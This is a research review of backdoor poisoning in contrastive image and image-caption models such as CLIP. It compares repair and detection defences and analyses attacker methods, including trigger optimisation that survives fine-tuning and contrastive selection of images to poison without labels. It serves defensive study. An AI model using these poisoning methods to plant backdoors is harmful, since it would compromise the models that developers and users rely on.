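The within-modality loss seems to do little against triggers that don't resemble the augmentations. When Singh and colleagues increased its weight to as much as 1,000, the attack success rate for the striped patch stayed about the same. Bansal and colleagues had found that success fell steadily as they raised the weight from 0.5 to 8, but their trigger was a noise overlay. Tripling the learning rate from its lowest setting did help against the striped patch, reducing the attack success rate from 89.1% to 16.8%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 55.5% to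 49.8%. Singh and colleagues infer that CleanCLIP removes such backdoors only by moving the model far from its poisoned state, rather than through the intended effect of the added loss.

PAR, short for "perturb and recover", moves the model on purpose. For a batch B of clean images, it measures how far the new image encoder φ has moved from the poisoned one, φ_P:

$$S_\phi=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_P(x)\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi_P(x)\big)$$

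Training lowers the normal CLIP loss while raising this distance, and a matching one for the text encoder, until each exceeds 2.15. At that threshold, the average cosine similarity is about −0.08, so the repaired encoder's embedding of an image is almost at right angles to the poisoned encoder's.

A change this large reduces accuracy surprisingly little. For the model with the striped patch, clean accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.0%, the same as with CleanCLIP. This is probably because CLIP depends only on the positions of images and captions relative to each other, so both encoders can turn together without affecting the match. The clean pairs preserve these relative positions for ordinary images, but none of them contains the trigger, so its link to the word "banana" weakens as the rest of the space moves.

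PAR's results only partly support this explanation. The method also adds noise and small cut-outs to its training images, which may account for some of its success against noise triggers. After PAR, the striped patch still worked 42.4% of the time, and 50.1% on a vision transformer. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that a patch is harder to remove than an overlay when clean data is scarce. Moving the whole model does not explain why a local trigger would be harder to remove.

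### Stronger pretraining and SigLIP

Bansal and colleagues' models had a zero-shot accuracy of only about 19%. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) examined whether CleanCLIP also works on more accurate models. They trained models on 3 million and 6 million image-caption pairs with several pretraining objectives and then applied CleanCLIP. The objectives that gave higher zero-shot accuracy also tended to make backdoors harder to remove. With the stronger objectives, CleanCLIP failed even after extensive tuning.

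If CleanCLIP works by disturbing the model, this result makes sense, because an encoder already trained on something like the within-modality loss would change less when trained on it again. But a better encoder may also learn the trigger more strongly, and the correlation between accuracy and persistence fits both explanations.

CleanCLIP has worked on some stronger models. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs and had an accuracy of 59.6%, and poisoned it through further training. CleanCLIP then reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%. That model had learned the trigger in a short final phase, after clean pretraining, whereas Verma and colleagues study the effects of varying pretraining itself. A backdoor learned late may be easier to remove. If so, experiments that poison a finished model, including those of Singh and colleagues, make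 repair look easier than it would be after poisoned pretraining.

Singh and colleagues also tested SigLIP, a relative of CLIP whose loss uses a sigmoid function to judge each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, whereas CLIP picks the right caption out of the batch. They again poisoned a finished model through further training, using the striped patch and the text watermark. PAR brought the attack success rate 20.2 points lower than CleanCLIP did for the patch and 56.7 points lower for the watermark. The watermark's success rate after CleanCLIP must therefore have been at least 56.7%, so the backdoor had clearly worked.

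The caption account predicts this result, because a loss that rewards similarity between a triggered image and its false caption should be enough to tie the trigger to the concept, whether or not the captions compete with one another. The result does not show how much poisoned data it would take to backdoor SigLIP if it were trained on poisoned pairs from the start.

More recently, in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) repair poisoned models with CleanCLIP's augmentations and most of its settings, but choose the clean pairs differently. They compare the objects a poisoned CLIP model identifies in an image with those a separate image-segmentation model finds, and use the mismatches to work out which labels the backdoor affects. They then include more pairs with those labels in the repair set. This could use the clean data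 more efficiently, but the method seems to share CleanCLIP's weakness against triggers that its augmentations do not resemble.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to build a CLIP backdoor that further training cannot remove. They report an attack success rate of 99.99% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and more than 99.90% under nineteen defences.

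These figures do not show how easily an attacker can poison a model through its data alone, because Liang and colleagues allow an attacker with full control over the training data, the training process or both. The first stage of their method uses a finished CLIP model to optimise a trigger that looks like a QR code, and produces the poisoned pairs. An optional second stage adds terms to the loss during the victim's training so that the model keeps both the backdoor and its normal abilities. An attacker who only supplies data could carry out the first stage but not the second.

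The first stage provides some evidence that a false caption has to be close to the target in meaning, and that merely mentioning the target is not enough. Replacing a caption entirely with "a photo of a banana" makes the poison easy to spot, so Liang and colleagues insert a phrase about the target into the original caption instead. They found that the original meaning then tends to dominate, which weakens the backdoor. To compensate, they select examples whose combined captions have an average embedding close to that of the target descriptions.

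They also give a theoretical reason for the backdoor's persistence. Let ε be a bound on the distance between the average triggered image and the average genuine image of the target, and m the distance between the average image of the target and the average image of other things. Under their assumptions, a small training step on clean data does not work against the backdoor if

$$m>\kappa\,\varepsilon$$

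where κ measures how unevenly changes to the weights affect different directions in the embedding space. When triggered images lie very close to genuine bananas, training that keeps bananas near their captions keeps the triggered images there as well. The ordinary caption attack gives no such guarantee, because it pulls triggered images towards the text and not towards the photographs. The theorem covers only small steps near the poisoned solution, and a large κ would make the condition hard to meet.

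How well a backdoor resists repair also depends on how carefully the defender tunes the repair. The BadCLIP paper reported that its attack, the predecessor of this one, still had a success rate of 89.6% after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues chose better settings for CleanCLIP and reduced the rate to 40.1%, with almost the same clean accuracy.

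## Whether poisoned examples hide inside the target cluster

CleanCLIP and PAR repair a model that has already learned a backdoor. A defender could instead find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain. Many detection methods look for a group of examples that lies apart from the rest, so their success depends on where the encoder places the poisoned ones.

A classifier assigns a triggered image to the target class if the image's embedding lies on the target's side of the boundary. Triggered images on that side can be scattered among the clean target images, where they would be hard to pick out, or they can form a tight group beside or in the middle of the clean images. Researchers describe both arrangements as clustering with the target, but a tight group is much easier to find.

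### The same poison with and without labels

Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive backdoors in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They added CTRL's ripple or a small square to genuine pictures of the target, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100. They trained ResNet-18 networks on this data, with labels or with SimCLR, BYOL or MoCo, and chose training lengths that made the supervised and contrastive networks about equally accurate.

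In a two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 embeddings from the supervised network, the poisoned images grouped well away from the clean images with the same target label. With contrastive training, the two groups largely overlapped.

Such plots distort distances, so Li and colleagues also counted neighbours. For each of 1,000 clean target images, they found the nearest neighbours in a pool of 800 clean images per class and 800 poisoned images. (The entanglement ratio in the CTRL paper instead counts the clean target images near triggered ones.) With supervised training, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images of any unrelated class. They were much more common with contrastive training, and for MoCo on CIFAR-100 they made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as clean target images.

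That last figure needs some caution because CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the stated pool sizes cannot apply to it. One percent of its 50,000 training images is 500, which is the number of training images in the target class. If Li and colleagues drew the poison from those images, as their description implies, the encoder was trained on no target-class images without the trigger, and some overlap would be unsurprising. The overlap still appears on CIFAR-10, where the poison covers only a tenth of the target class.

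Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training losses. A supervised network can link the trigger directly to the label. In contrastive training, the content of each poisoned image ties it to the target and the trigger ties the poisoned images to one another, so the encoder has to represent both the content and the trigger.

Two further measurements support this. In the first, they cut the SimCLR encoder off at several depths and trained a classifier on the output at each one. At an early layer, the classifier was 64.5% accurate and the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time, not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. At the end of the encoder, accuracy was 83.1% and the attack success rate was 86.4%. The link to the target class therefore developed along with the features used to recognise objects.

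They also estimated how much information a triggered image's embedding retains about the same image without the trigger. As the ripple grew stronger, this information quickly fell to its minimum in the supervised network, but the attack kept working. Contrastive attacks worked best while some of the information remained, and failed when the ripple was too strong or the square too large. With MoCo, the attack succeeded 45.6% of the time with a square 5 pixels wide, 64.3% with one 10 pixels wide and 0.8% with one 20 pixels wide.

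### Loss during training

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) identifies poisoned examples by their loss instead of their position. A trigger is usually easier to learn than an object, so the method flags the examples whose loss falls fastest early in training. In Li and colleagues' supervised networks, the loss on poisoned images dropped sharply within the first few passes through the data, but in their contrastive networks it fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean images.

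The table shows how much of the ripple poison ABL caught on CIFAR-10.

| Share of training images flagged | Supervised poison caught | Contrastive poison caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute the rise in the last column mainly to the low poisoning rate. But flagging 5% of the images at random would catch only about 5% of the poisoned ones, so the contrastive loss contains some information about which images carry the trigger, though too little to clean the data. Removing the flagged 5% would discard 2,500 images, about 198 of them poisoned, and leave about 302 of the 500 poisoned images. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, CTRL still succeeded close to half the time on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images.

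The early drop in loss returned when Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored encoder and its classifier on a small labelled set. The set included 50 poisoned images, and the loss on those fell much faster than the loss on clean ones.

### Detectors that search for a separate group

Activation clustering splits each class's embeddings into two groups and computes a silhouette score, which is high when the groups are well separated. It needs labels, so Li and colleagues supplied them for the test. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the method failed to identify which class contained the poison.

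SCAn, the statistical contamination analyser, models each embedding as the identity of its class plus ordinary variation, then looks for a class that fits better as a mixture of two groups. The CTRL paper tested it on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. With false alarms on 0.5% of the clean images, SCAn caught 28.0% of CTRL's triggered images. It caught 63.0% when a supervised network had learned the same ripple trigger, and 97.0% when a supervised network had learned a square. The two ripple results are the fairer comparison because the trigger is the same. Allowing false alarms on 2% of clean images did not raise the 28.0% detection rate against CTRL.

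For squares, the gap between the two kinds of training is smaller. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, Li and colleagues' later comparison gives 28.4% for contrastive training and 51.5% for supervised training. At 2%, the figures are 76.7% and 85.5%. They do not explain why the supervised figure is so far below the earlier 97.0%. One possible reason is that all the poisoned examples with squares in the later comparison kept their correct labels.

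Li and colleagues suggest that the overlap may also explain why a detector called STRIP failed, but their supervised results point to another cause. STRIP overlays various pictures on an input and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 0.8% of the images with a square under contrastive training, 2.4% under supervised training with correct labels, and 30.6% under supervised training with wrong labels. The labels therefore made more difference than the training method.

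Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that sends all images to a given class, and flags the model if the pattern for one class is abnormally small, which requires an anomaly index above 2. The index averaged 0.72 for the ripple trigger under contrastive training and 1.47 under supervised training, so the method missed the ripple in both cases. For square triggers, the index was 1.09 under contrastive training and 4.57 under supervised training, so the method caught them only under supervised training. Li and colleagues attribute the failure under contrastive training to the kind of trigger and to strong augmentation, which make it hard to recover a stable pattern.

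Fine-pruning gives clearer evidence of shared features. It deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, assuming that the backdoor uses them. Deleting about 240 neurons stopped the supervised attack. In the contrastive encoder, the attack success rate fell only about as fast as clean accuracy, so the trigger seems to use the same neurons as ordinary pictures. The backdoor still leaves some trace in the weights. When Li and colleagues instead removed the channels whose weights can most amplify small changes, the success rate fell to 14.3% and accuracy remained at 80.4%.

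### A tight group among the target pictures

In the same paper, Li and colleagues report that triggered CIFAR-10 images lie much closer together than the images of any clean class. Dai and colleagues also found dense groups of triggered images when they reran several attacks.

Li and colleagues used this to filter the training data. They ran DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters from points with many others within a fixed distance, and deleted the densest clusters. One setting removed 96.6% of the poison and 10.2% of the clean images, and the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time against a newly trained encoder. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but missed a fifth of the poison, and the attack succeeded 43.8% of the time. OPTICS, a related algorithm, removed 99.6% of the poison and no clean images, but took 1.5 hours instead of about ten seconds.

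A simple model shows how a group this easy to find can still produce the measured overlap. Suppose the clean target pictures lie around a centre, each at distance R and in its own direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most of these directions are nearly at right angles, so two clean pictures are about √2 × R, or 1.41R, apart. If all the triggered images sit in a clump at the centre, each clean picture is only R away from them.

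The clean images are then nearer to the triggered images than to each other. Li and colleagues' neighbour count would show strong overlap, even though the triggered images all lie in one spot. The CTRL paper's ratio has the same weakness. Its pool contains only clean images, so it cannot show whether a triggered image's closest neighbours are other triggered images.

The model also shows how activation clustering can fail. The silhouette score of a point is

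$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. Suppose the method divides the class correctly into clean and triggered images. For a triggered image, a is close to 0 and b is R, so s is about 1. For a clean picture, a is 1.41R and b is R, so s is about −0.29. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the target class carries the trigger, the average is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.29, or about −0.16. The correct division therefore gets a worse score than no separation at all, while a density measure would find the clump immediately.

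Real embeddings are less regular than this, and the clump need not be at the centre. But the failure of these detectors does not show that triggered images are thoroughly mixed with clean ones. The density results suggest that the triggered images form a tight group in or near the target region, at least for the ripple on CIFAR-10.

### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite for CLIP. The poisoned images had unusually few close neighbours, and standard outlier detection methods caught them. The researchers had trained their models on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download, with various kinds of poison included.

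The procedure needs no labels and no clean data. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect dataset and embeds every pair. A program then compares each image with the image and caption embeddings of a random batch, 2,048 pairs in these experiments, and measures the distance $d_k$ to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. This distance can serve as a score by itself. A refinement called SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor, divides it by the same distance for each of the image's neighbours and averages the results:

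$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image q. If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and each of its neighbours has its own 16th neighbour at 0.6, the score is 1.5. An image in a neighbourhood as crowded as those of its neighbours scores about 1.

Huang and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares ABL with the two distance scores.

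| Poison | Image encoder | Poisoning rate | Attack success | ABL | 16th-neighbour distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 100.0% | 27.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Patch, true captions | ResNet-50 | 0.07% | 95.0% | 63.5% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Patch, false captions | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 29.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| Patch, true captions | ViT-B/16 | 0.07% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 69.2% | 71.5% |
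| Transparent overlay | ViT-B/16 | 0.1% | 95.8% | 65.4% | 99.7% | 88.4% |

ABL does poorly here too, but in a different way than on CIFAR-10. Its 27.9% figure means that poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than clean ones during the first ten passes, while ABL relies on them having a lower loss. This is plausible, since a false caption is hard to match until the encoder has learned the patch, and few batches contain the patch. Detection was generally weaker with the vision transformer, but a defender can search for poisoned pairs with a ResNet-50 and train any other model on the cleaned data.

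Even a high AUC allows many false alarms when poison is very rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 2.3 million pairs are poisoned. To catch 95% of them with SLOF, the defender also has to flag 0.25% of the clean pairs, or about 5,750. For the patch with true captions, the defender has to flag 11.2% of the clean pairs, or about 258,000.

Discarding that many pairs lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on DAO, a variant of SLOF that also adjusts for the local dimension of the data, and trained again. The patch's success rate fell to 0.0% with both false and true captions. Clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2% with false captions and from 17.1% to 16.7% with true ones. Some poison survived for other triggers. A colour filter still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and a set of three triggers with three different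 targets succeeded 15.0% of the time.

Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL. The 15 minutes excludes the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings. The defender then has to train a second model on the cleaned data.

### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, and examined the images with the highest DAO scores. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", with captions describing whatever the link used to show. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset.

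They suspected that the repeated picture had become a trigger by accident. To test this, they searched for a small pattern that moves the embeddings of other images towards that caption when pasted on them. The search recovered a birthday cake. The pattern had a success rate of 92.4% on ImageNet test images with their own CLIP model, and 98.9% with a ResNet-50 model that the OpenCLIP project had released. The OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M, a larger collection than the one in which they counted the pictures.

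This search might produce a strong pattern for any caption, even without a backdoor, so Huang and colleagues also ran it twice for "great white shark". The resulting patterns succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random pixels. An encoder could also match a pattern that looks like a birthday cake to a caption about one simply because of the resemblance. A better control would be a model trained without those 798 pictures. The result still makes an accidental backdoor likely, and it shows that a high outlier score alone does not mean somebody planted the pair on purpose.

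### Dense in one study and sparse in the other

Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from how they sample the data. Li and colleagues clustered the whole CIFAR-10 training set, including all 500 poisoned images. Huang and colleagues compared each image with a random batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains on average 0.2 other poisoned images, so a triggered image's 16th neighbour is almost certainly clean and far away. A group that is dense in the full dataset can therefore look sparse in a sample. Huang and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and describe the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from the clean data.

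Changing the poisoning rate can even reverse a result. Huang and colleagues also tested local intrinsic dimensionality, a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. For the patch trigger, the score's AUC was 99.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 69.8% at 0.1% and 0.3% at 1%. The poisoned images went from having almost the highest scores in the dataset to almost the lowest, although the trigger and the kind of model were the same.

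Rarity does not explain everything, however. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch contains about 100 triggered images, so the 16th neighbour of any one of them should be another triggered image. If triggered images were as tightly packed as on CIFAR-10, the distance to that neighbour would be shorter than for clean images and the score would fail, but its AUC was still 100.0%. In CLIP, triggered images therefore seem to be farther from one another than clean images are from their near neighbours.

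The choice of distance may explain some of this. In Carlini and Terzis's model, the average similarity is 0.78 for triggered pairs and about 0.1 for ordinary ones. For vectors of length 1, these correspond to distances of about 0.66 and 1.34, so the triggered images are a tight group by average distance. But web collections contain many pictures of similar scenes, so a clean image may well have 16 neighbours closer than 0.66, and by near-neighbour distance the triggered images look isolated. Li and colleagues used average distances for their comparison with the clean classes. However, the CIFAR-10 poison was also dense under DBSCAN and OPTICS, which use near neighbours, so the encoders probably differ too.

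The poison also differs, because most CLIP attacks rely on false captions instead of real pictures of the target. Huang and colleagues' two ResNet-50 patch attacks used the same training objective. The one with true captions is closer to the image-only case, and catching 95% of its poisoned examples produced about 45 times as many false alarms as with the other attack. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that picture content draws poisoned images towards the target. But the two attacks had different poisoning rates, and neither group ran its method on the other's kind of encoder. Applying the same density measure to image-only and CLIP encoders, with the same trigger and poisoning rate, would show how much the result depends on the training objective.

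### Searching for the trigger inside the picture

The PatchSearch defense (Tejankar et al., 2023) looks for the part of an image that controls its embedding and tests what that part does when pasted onto other images. It can therefore work even if the poisoned images are thoroughly mixed with clean target images. But a trigger spread over the whole image has no single region to cut out.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, apply a similar idea to images that users submit to a finished model. Their method, CLIPGuard, divides an image x into a grid, usually 8 by 8, and masks one cell at a time. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image with cell i masked, the program measures how far the embedding moves:

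$$\Delta_i=\lVert f(x^{(i)})-f(x)\rVert$$

A segmentation model then outlines the objects and markings in the cells with the largest shifts. The program paints over each outlined region with plausible background and measures the change in the embedding and in its similarity to the best-matching captions. If the combined change exceeds a threshold, the program treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version.

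Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this on CLIP models they had fine-tuned with 10% poisoned images, a far higher rate than in the pretraining experiments. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIPGuard reduced the success rate of a square patch from 98.2% to 2.9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 91.1% to 86.3%. That loss is understandable because the most influential region in a clean picture is often the object itself, and removing a dog also lowers the picture's similarity to captions about dogs.

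They report how often attacks succeed after repainting, not how often CLIPGuard finds the trigger. The difference matters for the transparent overlay, which covers the whole image and so has no single region to remove. The overlay attack's success rate still fell from 97.3% to 6.2%, and they do not explain how. Repainting a few regions may disturb a faint overlay enough to disable it, or the method may repaint much of the picture. They did not test CTRL's ripple, which would be a useful check because masking one cell leaves the same pattern in all the others.

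## Whether learning without labels resists poisoning

Researchers had some reason to expect encoders trained without labels to be harder to poison than supervised networks. Most of the evidence came from work published between 2019 and 2022, and little of it involved an attacker who tampers with the pretraining data.

### The case for resistance

The standard supervised attack relies on false labels, which an attacker can't use when the dataset is unlabelled. Contrastive learning belongs to self-supervised learning, a family of methods that train without labels. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues write that for these methods "lacking labels makes it more challenging for adversaries to manipulate model predictions". They were summarising earlier findings about adversarial perturbation, and they treated backdoors as an open question.

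Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) reported in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that self-supervision can improve "robustness to adversarial examples, label corruption, and common input corruptions". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a trained model. Label corruption means wrong labels in the training data, and input corruptions are disturbances such as noise or blur. None of these threats involves an attacker who alters pretraining images.

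Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, which was trained on unchecked web data, lost less accuracy as a zero-shot classifier than ordinary ImageNet networks did on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image. This result concerned distribution shift, where the test images differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack. It doesn't show that a few hundred bad training examples would do little harm.

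The first attacks on image-only training also looked weak. In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues reported that Saha and colleagues' attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100, and asked whether self-supervised learning might be inherently resilient. The 2% figure is probably for the full ImageNet, because Saha and colleagues' averages for view-matching methods on ImageNet-100 ranged from 9.3% to 29.1%. Even those rates were low compared with those of supervised attacks.

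Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, used self-supervised pretraining to protect supervised models. Attack success rates fell from more than 90% to less than 2%. This is the strongest support for the claim that learning without labels resists poisoning, because the pretraining images did contain triggers.

### Choosing pictures instead of labels

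Saha and colleagues made up for the missing labels by adding the trigger only to images of the target class. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) give figures showing how much this choice matters. They put a patch trigger on 6% of the pretraining images in CIFAR-10 or 0.6% of those in ImageNet-100, trained encoders on the poisoned data and fitted linear probes on separate labelled images.

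Adding a trigger to randomly chosen images before training with SimCLR gave an attack success rate of 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on ImageNet-100. Adding the same trigger to the same number of images from a single class raised the rates to 95.3% and 75.0%. The training method was also the same, so the increase came from the choice of images.

Without labels, a false-label attack amounts to roughly marking examples at random, so the argument for resistance is correct for that attack. It does not cover an attacker who marks examples from only one class. At these poisoning rates, such an attacker marks about 60% of the class, even though the marked examples are a small part of the dataset.

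Random marking still lowered accuracy on triggered images. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.9% on clean images and 68.5% on triggered ones. With BYOL on ImageNet-100, it was 67.3% and 53.2%. The trigger made the encoders less reliable but did not move most images to any one class.

### Attackers who cannot recognise the classes

To mark a single class, an attacker must know which images belong to it. This is easy with pictures of dogs but not with specialist data such as CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who offers an unofficial download of an existing dataset like this one. The attacker has every image and can alter a small share of them, but cannot label any. Somebody posting pictures on the web would have less access to the dataset but would know more about which images belong to which class.

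Their simpler method embeds the images with a pretrained encoder and groups them with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The attacker then marks images from the smallest group that is large enough. In one run on CIFAR-10, 86.9% of the marked images came from one class. In some other runs, only about 20% did, which is not much better than random selection.

Their second method, contrastive selection, gives more consistent results. For an attacker who can mark M images, it scores every image x by

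$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_{x^{+}\in P_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+})-\sum_{x'\in N_x} f(x)^{\top}f(x')$$

where $P_x$ is the set of the M images most similar to x and $N_x$ is the set of the next M. The attacker finds the image with the highest score and marks its M nearest neighbours.

Suppose M is 3 and an image has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 to its three nearest neighbours and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the next three. Its score is 2.6 − 1.0 = 1.6. If the next three similarities were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be only 0.3. The rule therefore selects a compact group with a clear edge, often made up of one class. With a pretrained encoder, the selection took about ten seconds on one graphics card.

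The table compares success rates for random and contrastive selection. Because this attacker cannot choose a target in advance, the target is whichever class receives the most triggered images. Barlow Twins is another method that matches views without negatives.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, selected | ImageNet-100, random | ImageNet-100, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 88.2% | 1.2% | 74.5% |
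| MoCo v2 | 9.0% | 62.1% | 0.9% | 50.4% |
| BYOL | 6.1% | 41.4% | 6.5% | 72.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 12.2% | 44.3% | 0.9% | 73.9% |

Wang and colleagues say that on SimCLR, an attacker using contrastive selection comes within one percentage point of one who knows the labels. The difference was that small on ImageNet-100, where the attacker who knew the labels reached 75.0%, but it was about seven points on CIFAR-10.

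The attack needed both sums in the score on ImageNet-100. With only the first, 38.8% of the marked images came from the most common class, and the attack succeeded 1.8% of the time. With only the second, the figures were 44.4% and 3.3%. With both, 99.7% came from one class. This again suggests that the attack depends on keeping the trigger within one class.

The theory behind the rule is weaker than the results. Let X be a random training image and let S record whether it carries the trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker should maximise the mutual information between them:

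$$I(X;S)=H(X)-H(X\mid S)$$

where H measures uncertainty. Taken literally, this formula cannot help the attacker choose. The image determines S completely, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty in S alone, and that depends only on how many images the attacker marks. For 6% of the dataset it is about 0.33 bits, whether the marked images are all dogs or a random mixture. The preference for a single class comes from the approximation that Wang and colleagues use in practice, which compares images through a pretrained encoder.

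An attacker who knows nothing about the classes can therefore still plant a strong backdoor, but cannot choose in advance which class the triggered images will be assigned to. This limits an attacker who wants a particular mistake. The limitation rarely applies to everyday objects, since anyone can find pictures of a Rottweiler, and CorruptEncoder needed only three pictures of its target.

### Small changes to an input and changes to the training data

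The robustness results fail to carry over to poisoning for a different reason. Let $h_D$ be the classifier that results from training on a dataset D. It is robust around an image x if

$$h_D(x+\delta)=h_D(x)\quad\text{for every small change }\delta$$

A backdoor with trigger r and target t requires that

$$h_{D\cup P}(x\oplus r)=t\quad\text{for most images }x$$

where P is the poison and ⊕ adds the trigger. The first condition concerns a classifier trained on D. The second concerns a different classifier, because the attacker has changed the data. The same training method can produce a robust classifier from D and a backdoored one from D together with P. A visible square is also too large a change to fall under the first condition at all.

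Attackers who poison contrastive learning do not change labels, so training without labels does not stop them. CLIP's tolerance of noisy web data is also weak evidence of resistance, because ordinary caption errors vary, whereas poisoned captions repeatedly pair the same visual mark with the same concept. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 such pairs among three million to backdoor a model.

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues suggest that robustness to small input changes may conflict with robustness to backdoors. Contrastive training encourages the first by giving slightly different versions of an image similar embeddings, which helps a classifier give them the same label. In their account, training for this similarity also moves the embeddings of images with the trigger closer to those of the target class, which makes the encoder easier to backdoor.

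They call this speculation, and their experiments do not test it. A proper test would vary how invariant the encoder is and measure both kinds of robustness in the same models. The blurring experiment by Sun and colleagues is evidence against the part about backdoors, and Chen, Gui and colleagues found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. CTRL succeeded 40.1% to 81.1% of the time when the victim's augmentations did not include blurring, and 11.2% to 22.0% when they did.

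### Pretraining as a defence

The decoupling defence of Kunzhe Huang and colleagues applies to a supervised dataset in which an attacker may have altered both images and labels. The defender needs no clean data and proceeds in three stages:

1. Train an encoder with SimCLR on all the images, without their labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a classifier on top of it, using all the labels, including any false ones.
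3. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, discard the other labels, and retrain the whole network on the mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

Three attacks marked images from other classes with a patch, a transparent overlay or WaNet's slight warp, and gave them false labels. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time without the defence and between 0.4% and 1.7% of the time with it. On a subset of ImageNet, the defence reduced their success rates from between 90% and 96% to 0.3% or less.

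The first stage, training the encoder with SimCLR, is essential. When Huang and colleagues used an encoder from ordinary supervised training instead and kept the other stages, the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time. When they kept the SimCLR encoder and added only an ordinary classifier, the attacks succeeded 5% to 12% of the time.

The result makes sense for false-label poison because SimCLR does not use labels. A cat with a square in the corner and the label "truck" still looks like a cat, so the encoder places it among the cats. The classifier can then ignore the few "truck" labels among thousands of cats. Wang and colleagues' random marking fails to produce a targeted backdoor for much the same reason.

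Kunzhe Huang and colleagues also tested the label-consistent attack of Turner, Tsipras and Madry, which marks only images of the target class. They marked a quarter of that class, or 2.5% of CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate fell from about 99% to between 0.01% and 0.34%, although one would expect a backdoor from Saha and colleagues' account. Confining the poison to one class is evidently not enough to defeat the defence.

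The trigger may explain this. It was a square only 2 pixels wide, and even a 5-pixel square in a fixed corner had failed in the CTRL paper's tests. The label-consistent attack also distorts the marked images, which should hinder a contrastive attack that needs the image to connect the trigger with the target. The distortion is probably less important than the trigger, because the marked images were still near others of their class in a plot of the SimCLR embeddings.

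Huang and colleagues did not test the published attacks on self-supervised learning because, they said, those attackers must control parts of training other than the data, such as the loss. That is true of BadEncoder, but Saha and colleagues altered only images, and Carlini and Terzis altered only image-caption pairs. The experiments therefore left out the kind of poison most likely to defeat the first stage.

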